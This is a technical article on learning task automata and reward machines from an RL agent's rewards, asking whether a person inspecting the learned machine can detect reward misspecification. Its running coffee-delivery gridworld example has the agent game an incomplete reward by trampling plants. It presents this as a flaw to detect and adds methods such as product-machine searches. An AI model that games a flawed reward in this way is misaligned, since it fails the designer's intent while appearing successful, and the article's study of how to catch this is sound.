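# Whether task automata learned from rewards reveal reward misspecification or only reproduce it

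## How a task automaton is learned from an agent's rewards

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task from the events the agent encounters. Task automata are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers first wrote these machines by hand to specify what rewards an agent would receive and when. Since about 2019, they have also built programs that infer the machine from the agent's experience. An inferred machine often has only a few states, and some researchers have proposed that a person could read it to check whether the reward matches the designer's intended task. This check is difficult because the machine is inferred from the same reward that the person wants to check.

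### Rewards that depend on history

At each step in reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with some probability, and the agent receives a number called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

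The agent receives reward values but doesn't see the rule that produces them. Somebody had to program that rule, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020), and that person can make mistakes. The implemented reward, which the agent receives, can therefore differ from the intended reward, which would express what the designer wants.

Standard methods assume that the reward for a step is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a test environment called Office World, a grid of 9 by 12 cells with coffee, mail, an office, and decorations that break when the agent steps on them. When the task is to bring coffee to the office, stepping into the office should earn 1 if the agent has already picked up coffee and 0 if it has not.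 But the state includes only the agent's position on the grid, so the step is the same in both cases.

A task automaton supplies the missing memory. Its inputs are labels, which are named events or features such as "coffee" or "office". A labelling function, which is some kind of detector, maps each step in the environment to the set of labels that hold there, which is often empty. The sequence of labels from one episode is a trace. An agent that steps left onto the coffee, steps back, and walks two cells down into the office produces the trace (nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office). A trace is attainable if the environment allows it. For example, if the only door to the office leads through the coffee room, no attainable trace has the office before the coffee.

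A reward machine is a task automaton whose transitions also output rewards. In the compact form that *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses, it has four parts, ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states.
- u₀ is the start state, one of the members of U.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current state and the set of labels just read, and returns the next state.
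- δᵣ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

An agent that knows both its position and the current machine state has all the history it needs to predict the reward, so the reward is Markovian again over pairs (*s*, *u*). A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an open-ended count and cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a cell.

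### A coffee task with a forgotten plant

Take a small variant of Office World in which the decorations are potted plants. The designer wants the agent to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without ever stepping on a plant. Each cell carries at most one label. An episode ends when the agent has delivered coffee or run out of time, and stepping on a plant does not end it. (In the original, a broken decoration does. The change matters, because rewards can show the effect of a plant only if the agent can still go on to the office afterwards.)

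The machine for the intended reward has four states. Each entry gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | coffee | office | plant | no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | has coffee, 0 | start, 0 | failed, 0 | start, 0 |
| has coffee | has coffee, 0 | done, 1 | failed, 0 | has coffee, 0 |
| done | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |
| failed | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 |

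The implemented reward forgets the plant, and three states are enough.

| Current state | coffee | office | plant | no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | has coffee, 0 | start, 0 | start, 0 | start, 0 |
| has coffee | has coffee, 0 | done, 1 | has coffee, 0 | has coffee, 0 |
| done | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |

The trace (coffee, plant, office) earns rewards of 0, 0, 0 under the first machine and 0, 0, 1 under the second. A trace that earns different rewards under two automata is called a distinguishing trace. The rule about plants is a missing constraint, which is a prohibition or condition that the designer wants but the implemented reward leaves out.

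Whether the omission does harm depends on the floor plan. Reward misspecification is a difference between the intended and the implemented reward that changes which behaviour is best. Suppose the quickest route crosses a plant and takes 10 steps, while the quickest clean route takes 12. With γ = 0.9, the implemented reward makes the first route worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and the second 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, so a well-trained agent tramples the plant. Under the intended reward, the first route is worth nothing. Trampling the plant is then gaming, behaviour that earns the implemented reward while failing the designer's intention. On a grid with no plant on the quickest route, the two rewards favour the same behaviour and nobody would notice the difference.

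The decorations are easy to leave out of a description of the Office World coffee task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in prose as going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and includes the decorations only in its reward machine.

Two conventions affect what a reader sees in such a machine. Neither "done" nor "failed" gives any further reward, so a learner that fits rewards alone could merge them. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) defines separate accepting and rejecting states, and the four-state table does the same. The paper also leaves loops implicit, so the machine stays in its current state if no written transition applies. Drawn this way, the three-state machine has only two arrows, one for coffee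 and one for the office, and the word "plant" does not appear.

### Inferring the machine from experience

The task automata in both tables are hand-written rather than inferred from data. Writing them takes effort, and Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call the job daunting when it includes the labelling function. The agent's designer often does not know the structure of the reward.

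Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, set out a loop that much later work shares:

1. The agent runs an episode, and the program records the trace and the rewards.
2. The program compares those rewards with the ones its current hypothesis machine predicts. If they match, training simply continues.
3. If they differ, the program adds the trace and its rewards to a set of counterexamples and looks for the machine with the fewest states that fits the whole set.
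4. The agent trains its policy with the new machine as its memory, and the episodes it runs while training go back to the first step.

On the coffee task with the implemented reward, this procedure might start with the hypothesis of a machine that always gives a reward of 0. The agent wanders to the coffee and then to the office, receiving 0 and 1, which contradicts the hypothesis. The smallest machine that fits this episode has no memory and gives 1 for reaching the office. In a later episode, the agent enters the office, finds the coffee, and returns to the office, receiving 0, 0, and 1. Reaching the office has now given both 0 and 1, so the machine needs a second state. Several two-state machines fit both episodes, including one that rewards any second visit to the office, with or without coffee. Further episodes rule out the incorrect ones.

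Eventually the agent steps on a plant between the coffee and the office and still earns a reward of 1. That episode contradicts the four-state machine the designer wanted, so the loop would discard that machine if the search ever found it.

The convergence proof of Xu and colleagues depends on choosing a machine with the fewest states, a form of Occam's razor. This requirement also makes the search computationally hard, since deciding whether any machine with at most *k* states fits a set of traces is an NP-complete problem. They prove that, with long enough episodes, the loop will almost surely arrive at a machine that agrees with the implemented reward on every attainable trace. For a grid of 108 cells and a three-state machine, the episode length they prove sufficient is 2¹¹¹ − 1 steps, about 2.6 × 10³³. Their Office World runs used episodes of 1,000 steps and a faster inference method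 that the proof does not cover. The practical results were still good. In a driving task, the final machine from a typical run differed from the true one but agreed with it on every attainable trace. In Office World, the agent reached the best policy within 150,000 training steps, while two methods without a learned machine were at 60 per cent of the best average reward after 200,000. The main reason for learning the machines was to speed up training in this way, and readability was an added benefit.

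The loop also depends on clean data. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that if the same trace earns different rewards on different occasions, no reward machine fits both records, so the program must first estimate average rewards from repeated samples. If the labelling function makes mistakes, a single contradiction may come only from a sensor error. Parac and colleagues therefore relearn the machine when the average mismatch over many episodes passes a threshold, and let their learner leave unlikely traces unexplained.

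Learners differ mainly in how they carry out the search:

- Some translate it into a logical satisfiability problem and pass it to a solver, as Xu and colleagues do in the basic version of their algorithm.
- State-merging methods begin with a large machine that stores every trace and shrink it.
- Inductive logic programming treats the machine as a set of logical rules that must account for the traces; Furelos-Blanco and colleagues work this way, and *FORM* (2025) extends the approach to first-order logic, where one rule can cover "all yellow checkpoints".
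- Discrete optimisation, which includes the local search and integer programming that *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) surveys, looks for the machine that scores best on a numerical objective.
- Program synthesis builds the machine as a short program that generates the observed behaviour.
- Active learners put questions to an oracle that can say how a given trace should come out.
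- Statistical learners treat the machine's state as a hidden variable and estimate it from the episodes.

Some methods learn from more than labels and rewards, which matters when using the learned machine to look for faults in the reward. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sort traces by whether they reached the goal, ended in failure or stopped before doing either. In their Office World tasks the last two both earn 0, so the learner identifies failure from how the episode ended. A "failed" state in such a machine may therefore reflect that signal and provide no information about the reward. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the learned machine to fit an automaton proposed by a language model, which could add a constraint that the reward lacks. Other methods are less relevant to this question. Shehab and colleagues and *Learning Reward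 Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infer machines from an agent's behaviour without seeing rewards, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds them from task descriptions in ordinary language.

### The claim that a person can check the result

In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2023), Abate, Almulla and colleagues make the strongest claim for inspecting a learned automaton. They use a statistical learner, and their automaton is slightly simpler than a reward machine. It marks some states as accepting, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches one of them. They call the result an interpretable encoding of the task, "so a human can verify that the agent's learnt tasks have no misspecifications". In the longer 2022 version, they explain that a bare numerical reward is hard for a person to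 interpret and to check against the desired behaviour, whereas the automaton lays out the whole task.

A task automaton with four states and named transitions looks much easier to inspect than a reward function that was itself learned. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argued that people need to be able to audit learned rewards, and applied saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. It found that the learned rewards often relied on accidental features of the environment, and that the existing tools often picked up changes in reward that did not matter.

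The objection is that the learner is judged only by how well it matches the implemented reward. If the designer forgot to include the plant, the learner has nothing to recover it from, and the better it works, the more exactly it copies the omission. A person who trusts the automaton because an algorithm derived it from data may become more confident in a faulty task.

A defender can grant all of this and reply that the reader already knows that plants matter and doesn't need to learn it from the machine. The machine has to show the implemented task clearly enough for the reader to notice the mismatch. On this view the machine must copy that task exactly, since a reader who studies an unfaithful machine is checking a different task. A learned machine can be unfaithful by containing spurious states or transitions, which correspond to nothing in the implemented reward, and Abate and colleagues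 prove that the agent's experience cannot always rule these out.

Reproducing a reward and revealing a misspecification therefore need separate tests. An automaton *reproduces* the implemented reward on a set of traces if it assigns every trace the same rewards that the agent would receive. This does not depend on a human reviewer. An automaton *reveals* a misspecification if it lets a reviewer find a fault they would otherwise have missed. An automaton can do both, but it can also reproduce a reward perfectly and reveal nothing because the reviewer does not notice that the plant is missing.

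Revealing a fault also achieves less than the verification Abate and colleagues describe, because finding one mistake does not show that there are no others. Their experiments do not settle whether people can use learned automata to find faults or to verify that there are none, since they measure how long the learner takes on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells and automata of up to five states, without human readers.

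The word "otherwise" in the second definition means that the automaton must be compared with other ways of checking the reward. A designer who wrote the reward as twenty lines of code can reread the code or watch the trained agent walk through a plant, so the automaton has to improve on these two easy checks. If the reward is inside a trained network or another company's simulator, the automaton may be the only description of the task that a person can read.

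## Why a faithful learned automaton keeps the flaws of its reward

Suppose Ada and Ben each want an agent to fetch coffee in the office with the potted plants. Ada wants her plants left intact, but Ben doesn't care what happens to his, which are plastic. Both write the same reward code, which gives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office and has no term for the plants. Ada forgot about them, and Ben had no reason to mention them. Each then runs the same automaton learner on the same floor plan.

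The learner records labels and rewards, and neither includes what Ada wants. If both runs use the same random seed, they match step for step and end with the same three-state machine. With different seeds, the machines may differ by chance, but not because of what Ada or Ben wanted. Someone who sees one of these machines without knowing whose it is cannot tell whether the reward is misspecified, because the same reward is misspecified for Ada but not for Ben.

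The reasoning has three premises:

1. The learner's input is the environment, with its labels, and the implemented reward.
2. Designers with different intentions can write the same reward, and the learner then gives them the same automaton.
3. A reward is misspecified only relative to an intention.

The automaton alone therefore cannot show which designer has the wrong reward. Misspecification is by definition relative to an intention, so any weakness in this argument must be in its claims about what the learner receives.

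The labels can reveal some of the designer's intention, because someone chose them. Ben would have little reason to build a plant detector unless plants mattered, so a reader who notices that the plant label never changes anything in the machine might ask why the detector exists. But unused labels are common. The full Office World of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight labels: coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations. The coffee task, written correctly, leaves five of them unused. If the designer forgets the decorations, six are unused, and only a reader who already cares about decorations can pick out the one that matters.

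### Why gaming stays the best policy

If the learned machine is faithful, training the agent on it instead of on Ada's original code makes no difference to the problem.

Take any policy π. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each run is, and rewards play no part in that. Write H(λ)ₜ for the reward that the learned machine assigns at step t of trace λ, and A(λ)ₜ for the implemented reward at the same step. The value of π under the learned machine is

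V_H(π) = Σ P(run | π) · [H(λ)₀ + γH(λ)₁ + γ²H(λ)₂ + …],

where the sum covers every run that can happen and λ is the trace of that run. If the machine reproduces the implemented reward on every attainable trace, each H(λ)ₜ equals A(λ)ₜ. The bracket is then the same for both, and V_H(π) = V_A(π). This holds for every policy, good or bad, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. The machines may still disagree on traces that the environment forbids. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) has a general definition that fits this case: the paper counts two machines as equivalent on a chosen set of input sequences if their outputs match on every sequence in the set.

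Xu and colleagues combine this equality with their convergence result to prove that their agent ends up with an optimal policy. This guarantee is useful when the reward is correct, but with Ada's reward it means that the agent learns to trample plants.

Suppose that on Ada's floor the quickest route to the coffee and then to the office takes 6 steps and crosses a plant, while the quickest route that avoids plants takes 10. With γ = 0.9 as before, the two routes have discounted returns of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 under the implemented reward.

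| Behaviour | Implemented reward | Learned machine | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, over a plant | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10 steps, clean | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| never delivers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the discount factor doesn't help. For any γ between 0 and 1, γ⁵ is larger than γ⁹, and at γ = 1 the two routes tie. Since learned machines tend to speed up training, using one here may mainly make the agent start trampling sooner.

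A common way of testing learned machines has the same limitation. Parac and colleagues verify a machine by checking that its path through each trace fits the trace's category, such as success or failure. If the implemented task counts a delivery over a broken plant as a success, a machine with no rule about plants passes this check.

### Learners that receive more than the reward

The argument about Ada and Ben fails for a learner that also receives some evidence of what a person wants, which demonstrations can supply. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a machine from the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally, without seeing any rewards. If that agent trained on Ada's code, its behaviour includes the trampling, and the learner will infer a reward that favours trampling. But suppose Ada walks the route herself and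 takes the 10-step detour. The detour would be a mistake under the three-state machine, since the 6-step route earns more reward. A learner that assumes she is acting optimally must therefore find another machine that explains the detour, such as one with a plant rule.

Such behaviour is limited evidence because many machines can lead to the same optimal behaviour, and Shehab and colleagues prove only that their method finds one of them. The proof also requires the demonstrator's choices after every sequence of labels that the environment allows, up to a certain length, including sequences in which the demonstrator has already stepped on a plant. The agent in their mathematical model randomizes its actions enough to supply these cases, but Ada would not, because she carefully avoids stepping on plants.

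A learner can also build an automaton from a person's answers to questions. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a learner called Remap that shows a teacher two sequences and asks which is better, or whether they are equally good. Occasionally it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a sequence that the automaton gets wrong, with the correct value. As the teacher, Ada would rank (coffee, office) above (plant, coffee, office), so an automaton that fits her answers needs a plant rule. If the teacher is instead a program that looks up the implemented reward, the learned automaton will lack the plant rule, just as the reward does.

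Hsiung and colleagues found that Remap learned correct machines from teachers who answer consistently. This is difficult for a human teacher, because accepting or rejecting a proposed automaton requires finding its faults, and it is unclear whether people can do that. They propose an alternative in which the learner compares its machine with the teacher's answers on sampled sequences, which makes the result approximately correct with high probability.

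Prior knowledge can constrain the machine's shape. Both papers by Shehab and colleagues include an optional rule that if a label moves the machine to a new state, repeating that label leaves it there. The later paper recommends the rule for tasks in which it doesn't matter how long each stage lasts. A learner that fits rewards could use it too. Suppose a bug in Ada's code made coffee count only after two consecutive steps at the coffee machine. Then (coffee, office) would get a reward of 0 and (coffee, coffee, office) a reward of 1. No machine that obeys the rule can fit both, so the search would fail and Ada would know something was wrong.

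But the rule itself might be wrong. In the driving task of Xu and colleagues, a car on an ordinary road must stop at an intersection for exactly one time step, so a second "stop" label correctly sends the machine to a violation state. The rule would forbid that transition.

An automaton learned from Ada's answers or her walking describes what she wants rather than what her code rewards. Someone still has to compare the two to find the fault.

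### Comparing the learned machine with the intended one

The argument about the two designers assumes a reader who has nothing but the automaton, whereas Ada also knows what she wanted. She can make the comparison exact by writing her intention down as a second machine, such as the four-state one for the coffee task. A program can then compare the two machines by running them in parallel on the same labels:

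1. Begin with the pair (start, start), where the first entry is the state of the intended machine and the second is the state of the learned one.
2. For each label, move both machines and compare the rewards they output.
3. If the rewards differ, stop and report the labels read so far.
4. Otherwise, put the new pair at the end of a queue, unless it has come up before, and go on with the next pair in the queue.

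Because the queue handles shorter traces first, the first mismatch occurs on a shortest distinguishing trace. The combined machine is called a product machine. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) uses one to test an implementation against a specification, and the product enters an error state when the two disagree.

For the coffee task the whole search fits in a small table. Steps with no label never change the pair.

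| Pair (intended, learned) | coffee | office | plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start, start) | (has coffee, has coffee) | no change | (failed, start) |
| (has coffee, has coffee) | no change | (done, done), both pay 1 | (failed, has coffee) |
| (failed, start) | (failed, has coffee) | no change | no change |
| (done, done) | no change | no change | no change |
| (failed, has coffee) | no change | mismatch: 0 against 1 | no change |

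The search examines at most five of the 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs. It reports the trace (plant, coffee, office) if it tries "plant" before "coffee", and (coffee, plant, office) otherwise. Ada can understand either trace without studying the machines, because both show that the agent broke a plant and was still rewarded for delivering coffee.

The shortest trace that distinguishes two reward machines with n and m states has at most n + m − 1 labels. Counting pairs of states gives only a weaker limit of nm. The tighter limit comes from partition refinement, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a standard way to remove redundant states from a machine. The procedure starts with the n + m states of both machines in a single group. The first round separates states that output different rewards for the same label. Each later round separates states that the same label sends to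 different groups. Two states that separate in round k give different rewards on some trace of k labels. Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most n + m − 1 rounds. Lee and Yannakakis give the same limit in *Conformance Testing* for a single machine without redundant states, where N − 1 inputs are enough to tell any two of its N states apart.

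In the coffee task there are seven states to sort:

- Round 1 separates the two "has coffee" states from the rest, because only they pay for reaching the office.
- Round 2 separates the two "start" states from the dead ends. It also separates the "has coffee" states from each other, because a plant spoils the delivery only in Ada's machine.
- Round 3 separates the two "start" states, which matches the three-label trace and is well under the limit of 4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

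The dead ends, meaning both "done" states and "failed", never separate.

Automata that only accept or reject have a slightly lower limit, because their accepting and rejecting states are already in separate groups before the first label. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, give this limit as m + n − 2 and report that no smaller limit holds in general.

### Making sure the trace can happen

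The product of the two machines leaves out the floor plan, so it can include sequences that cannot occur in the environment. If the plants stood behind glass, or if the simulator ended every episode at the first broken pot, the sequence (plant, coffee, office) could never occur. The mismatch would then be harmless, at least until somebody moved the plants or changed the simulator.

To find a trace that can occur, the program searches over triples of the agent's cell, the state of the intended machine and the state of the learned machine, taking only steps that the environment allows. On a grid of 108 cells there are 108 × 4 × 3 = 1,296 triples. A shortest path never visits the same triple twice, so if the machines disagree on any attainable trace, they disagree on one of at most 1,296 steps. If an episode's time limit is shorter than 1,296 steps, the program also has to check the length of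 the trace it finds.

The corresponding limit that Xu and colleagues prove is 2¹⁰⁸ × 9 − 1, or about 2.9 × 10³³ steps. It is so large because they first convert the environment into a deterministic automaton that reads only labels, which may need a state for every possible set of cells. Shehab and colleagues (2026) avoid this conversion. To prove how much behaviour their learner must observe, they run the true machine, the learned machine and the environment together and cut out any loops, which gives a limit of the number of cells times the square of the number of machine states. Applied to the convergence proof of Xu and colleagues, the same reasoning reduces the sufficient episode length for a three-state machine on 108 cells to 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 steps, which is within the 1,000-step episodes that Xu and colleagues used in practice.

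Searching with the environment also produces a complete cell-by-cell route that Ada can replay in the simulator. If her code returns a reward of 1 for that route, the fault is in the reward. If it returns 0, the learned machine is wrong about the reward, and her reward is fine on this trace.

An attainable mismatch may still leave the best behaviour unchanged, for example when no plant lies on the quickest route. Ada can check this by computing the best policy for the learned machine and scoring it with the intended machine. On her floor that policy scores 0, although another policy could score 0.39.

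### What the automaton adds to a written intention

If Ada can write the intended machine, she could skip the learned one. It would be simplest to use her own machine as the reward. If she can't replace the reward, perhaps because it is part of another company's simulator, she can run her machine alongside the agent and compare its rewards with the actual ones in every episode. Errors in an automaton learner can't affect this comparison because it doesn't use one.

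However, comparing episodes checks only the traces that occur. With four possible readings at each step (coffee, office, plant or nothing), there are 4¹⁰ traces of ten steps, slightly over a million. The product search covers traces of every length with 20 comparisons of rewards. It can also flag a combination that no episode contains. For example, the agent may have delivered coffee in some episodes and stepped on plants in others, but never both in the same episode. Ada's direct comparison then finds nothing. The smallest machine that fits these episodes has no memory of plants, so it gives a reward of 1 for (plant, coffee, office), and the product search reports the trace.

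That report is a guess, even though it is correct for Ada's code. If her code did withhold the reward after a broken plant, the same episodes would have produced the same machine, and the report would have been a false alarm. She can check by replaying the route, but she has no such check for faults that the learned machine lacks. If a fault appears only after a particular sequence of ten labels and the agent never produces that sequence, the learner has no evidence of the fault and the product search will not report it. Searching all traces of the learned machine covers all traces of the reward only if the machine is faithful.

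Testers of software and communication protocols have long faced the same difficulty. They have a specification machine and a black box whose outputs they can observe. Lee and Yannakakis point out that for any test sequence, there is a faulty machine that passes it. Testers therefore have to assume a maximum number of states for the black box, usually the number in the specification.

Once testers make that assumption, they can check the box completely without learning an automaton. Lee and Yannakakis give a method for boxes that can be reliably reset. Its test length grows in proportion to pn³, where n is the number of states in the specification and p is the number of possible inputs. With four states and four inputs, pn³ is 256. This may be the better option if Ada can feed labels straight into the reward code. But if an agent must walk to a plant to produce the label "plant", each test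 becomes a navigation problem, and a machine learned from episodes the agent has already run is more attractive.

Neither method helps if the written intention has the same gap as the reward. Ada forgot the plants when she wrote the code, and if she forgets them again when she writes the machine, the two will agree on every trace. Shehab and colleagues warn that reward machines written by hand are prone to specification errors, so a mismatch may also mean that the error is in Ada's machine rather than the code. Agreement between the two is better evidence if the intended machine comes from a separate source. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes that people can derive reward machines from other formal languages and from natural language, so that source might be the instructions a customer wrote before anybody programmed the reward.

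### Checking a single rule

Ada can find her mistake without a complete description of the task. She can write one rule, such as "no reward after a broken plant", as an automaton with two states, "clean" and "trampled". Breaking the first plant moves it to "trampled", where it stays. The program pairs this automaton with the learned machine and looks for a label that earns a reward while the rule is in "trampled". Starting from (start, clean), breaking a plant leads to (start, trampled), getting coffee leads to (has coffee, trampled), and reaching the office gives a reward of 1. This is the same faulty trace as before.

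A rule violation can take longer to show up than a difference between two complete machines, because a single trace has to both break the rule and earn the reward. *Length of the Shortest Word in the Intersection of Regular Languages* (2009) proves that the shortest sequence accepted by both of two automata, with m and n states, can have up to mn − 1 symbols. For a three-state machine and a two-state rule, it takes at most 5 labels to reach a state one step from the violation. With ten states each, it could take 99 labels, whereas 19 would be enough to tell two ten-state reward machines apart. A program can handle either number easily, but a person would find a trace of 100 labels hard to follow.

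If the machine satisfies one rule, Ada still doesn't know whether it respects her other wishes. The three-state machine satisfies "no reward without coffee" on every trace but still gives reward when the agent tramples plants. She also has to choose between rules about rewards and rules about behaviour. "No reward after a broken plant" is weaker than "never break a plant", and even her own four-state machine expresses only the weaker rule. Once the agent has broken one plant, or no longer has time for a clean delivery, that machine gives no reward whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to spare the remaining plants. Comparing the learned machine with the four-state one would not reveal this problem. To enforce the stronger rule, Ada would have to check the trained policy or add a penalty for each broken plant.

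## Why the same rewards fit several automata, some with false steps

Suppose Ada has added the plants to her code, so the implemented reward now matches the four-state machine she intended. If she learns a new automaton from this reward, any fault in it must come from the learner. Such faults can occur even with perfect sensors and unlimited episodes, because the same experience can fit several automata and the learner has to pick one.

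### A step that the building requires and the reward does not

Suppose the office has a single door, and the mail lies in the cell in front of it. Ada's code ignores the mail, but an agent that delivers coffee always crosses the mail cell just before it enters the office. Her four-state machine fits every episode, but so does a five-state machine that gives a reward at the office only after the agent has picked up coffee and then touched the mail. The trace (coffee, office) earns 1 under the first machine and 0 under the second. That trace is not attainable in this building, so no episode can distinguish the two machines.

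Abate and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their agent observes its position and its reward, but not the state of the task automaton. They call two automata observationally equivalent in an environment if, whatever the agent does, both give the same probability to every sequence of observations. Their Theorem 1 is that different automata can be observationally equivalent, even when they accept different traces. The proof is a counterexample in a house of 5 by 5 cells, where the agent can reach one labelled cell only by crossing another label immediately beforehand. Every possible episode in this house fits both an automaton that rewards the agent for reaching the second label and one that requires it to reach both labels in order.

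By Corollary 1, nobody can in general verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even when they fully know the environment and the model that combines it with the automaton. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a human can verify the learned task.

The two statements can be partly reconciled. Observationally equivalent automata agree on every attainable trace, so if Ada checks the learned machine on attainable traces only, she has checked her reward for this building. But the machine's diagram doesn't show which paths the building allows. Abate and colleagues also want their automata to carry over to new environments. An agent that has learned to pick up a key before opening a door in one house should be able to use this in the next. The false step matters when the environment changes. If Ada's office gained a second door, the five-state machine would give no reward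 to an agent that brought coffee through that door.

The five-state machine includes an unwanted rule that the agent must fetch the mail. Ada can search her own code and find no such rule, but she can't check if the reward is inside another company's simulator. She then can't tell from the episodes whether the simulator requires the mail or the step is a quirk of the floor plan, because both would produce exactly the same episodes. Two different rewards can therefore lead to the same record of experience, just as Ada's and Ben's different intentions led to the same reward.

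### Removing the false step

Abate and colleagues call this problem environmental bias and add a repair step to their learner to find the automaton that explains the data with the fewest labels. The program treats each label in turn as irrelevant to the task. It merges any states connected by an arrow with that label, then runs all the recorded traces through the smaller automaton. If the automaton still accepts and rejects the right traces, the program drops the label. For a five-state automaton on the 5 by 5 grid, the repair took 0.8 milliseconds.

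The repair works in Ada's building. Assuming that the mail has no effect merges the states "has coffee" and "has coffee and mail", and the automaton still reproduces the rewards in every recorded trace. The same assumption about coffee fails because the agent has sometimes walked over the mail and into the office without coffee and earned nothing.

Abate and colleagues acknowledge that the repair removes only labels that never matter. If the task were to fetch the mail, then coffee, then go to the office, the agent would cross the mail cell a second time on its way to the office, and the learned automaton might require both visits. Assuming that the mail has no effect would then fail because the first visit does matter, so the false second visit would remain. They suggest a further check for groups of states that completely surround another label.

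Some designers add such steps on purpose. *RM-VLM* generates machines from task descriptions and includes physical preconditions even when they are not part of the task. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, the machine requires it to be unlocked first, so a camera error that makes the drawer appear open cannot end the task early. The extra step makes the agent more robust, but a reviewer needs to know that it comes from how the drawer works and was never specified as part of the task.

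### A required step that disappears

Now suppose the coffee machine, instead of the mail, stands in front of the only office door. In this version of the coffee task, which Parac and colleagues discuss, every agent that reaches the office has already passed the coffee. An automaton that rewards reaching the office therefore fits all the traces, and it has fewer states than one that also tracks coffee. Parac and colleagues explain that their own learner would leave coffee out, as would methods that look for the smallest automaton, such as those of Xu and colleagues and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. They call this overgeneralisation, because the automaton also accepts traces that the environment cannot produce.

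Ada's reward requires coffee, but the learned machine appears to pay an agent that arrives empty-handed.

| Floor plan | Steps in the learned machine | Fault that Ada sees | What her code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in front of the only office door | coffee, mail, office | An unwanted rule about mail | Ignores the mail |
| Coffee in front of the only office door | office | A missing constraint about coffee | Requires coffee |

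The repair step of Abate and colleagues also removes a real step. On the second floor plan, merging "start" with "has coffee" doesn't contradict any recorded trace, so the program drops coffee from an automaton that had it right. A learner will add false steps if it keeps every label that always comes before a reward, and will lose real steps if it drops every label it doesn't need to fit the traces. More episodes in the same building don't help with either error.

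The product search can at least identify these cases, because the mismatches on (coffee, office) in the first building and on (office) in the second disappear when the search includes the floor plan. Such a mismatch is not evidence of a fault in the reward, but it does not rule out that fault either.

Parac and colleagues point out that sensor errors can help the learner. If the office detector goes off by mistake before the agent has reached the coffee, and the episode continues without a reward, the learner has some evidence that the office alone is not enough to earn the reward.

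### When states describe the environment

In the coffee task, each state of the machine is a stage of the task. This isn't true of every learned machine, because some learning methods search for a machine that gives the agent a good memory of its surroundings.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, illustrate this with the cookie domain. Three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the blue or the green room, chosen at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears in one of the two rooms at random.

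They compare three machines that all define the same reward, 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise:

- The smallest machine that predicts the reward has no useful memory. "Ate a cookie" is itself a label, so a single state is enough.
- A three-state machine supports the best behaviour. Its states tell the agent to press the button, try the blue room, or go to the green room.
- The machine they call "perfect" has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

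A perfect machine remembers everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next. Formally,

Pr(next observation, reward | whole history) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, machine state, action).

Fitting such predictions directly would take a lot of computation, so the learner uses a simpler score. For each machine state *u* and current set of labels σ, it collects the set N(u, σ) of label sets that came next in the data. It then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all recorded steps, which favors machines that leave few possibilities for the next label set.

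Suppose an agent is in the hallway, the cookie is in the green room, and the learner skips repeated labels, as it can to save time. With the one-state machine, five labels can come next: the orange room, the blue room with or without a cookie, and the green room with or without a cookie. This step adds log 5 ≈ 1.61 to the total the learner minimizes. If the four-state machine is in the state "cookie in the green room", only three labels can come next: the orange room, the blue room without a cookie, and the green room with one. The step then adds log 3 ≈ 1.10.

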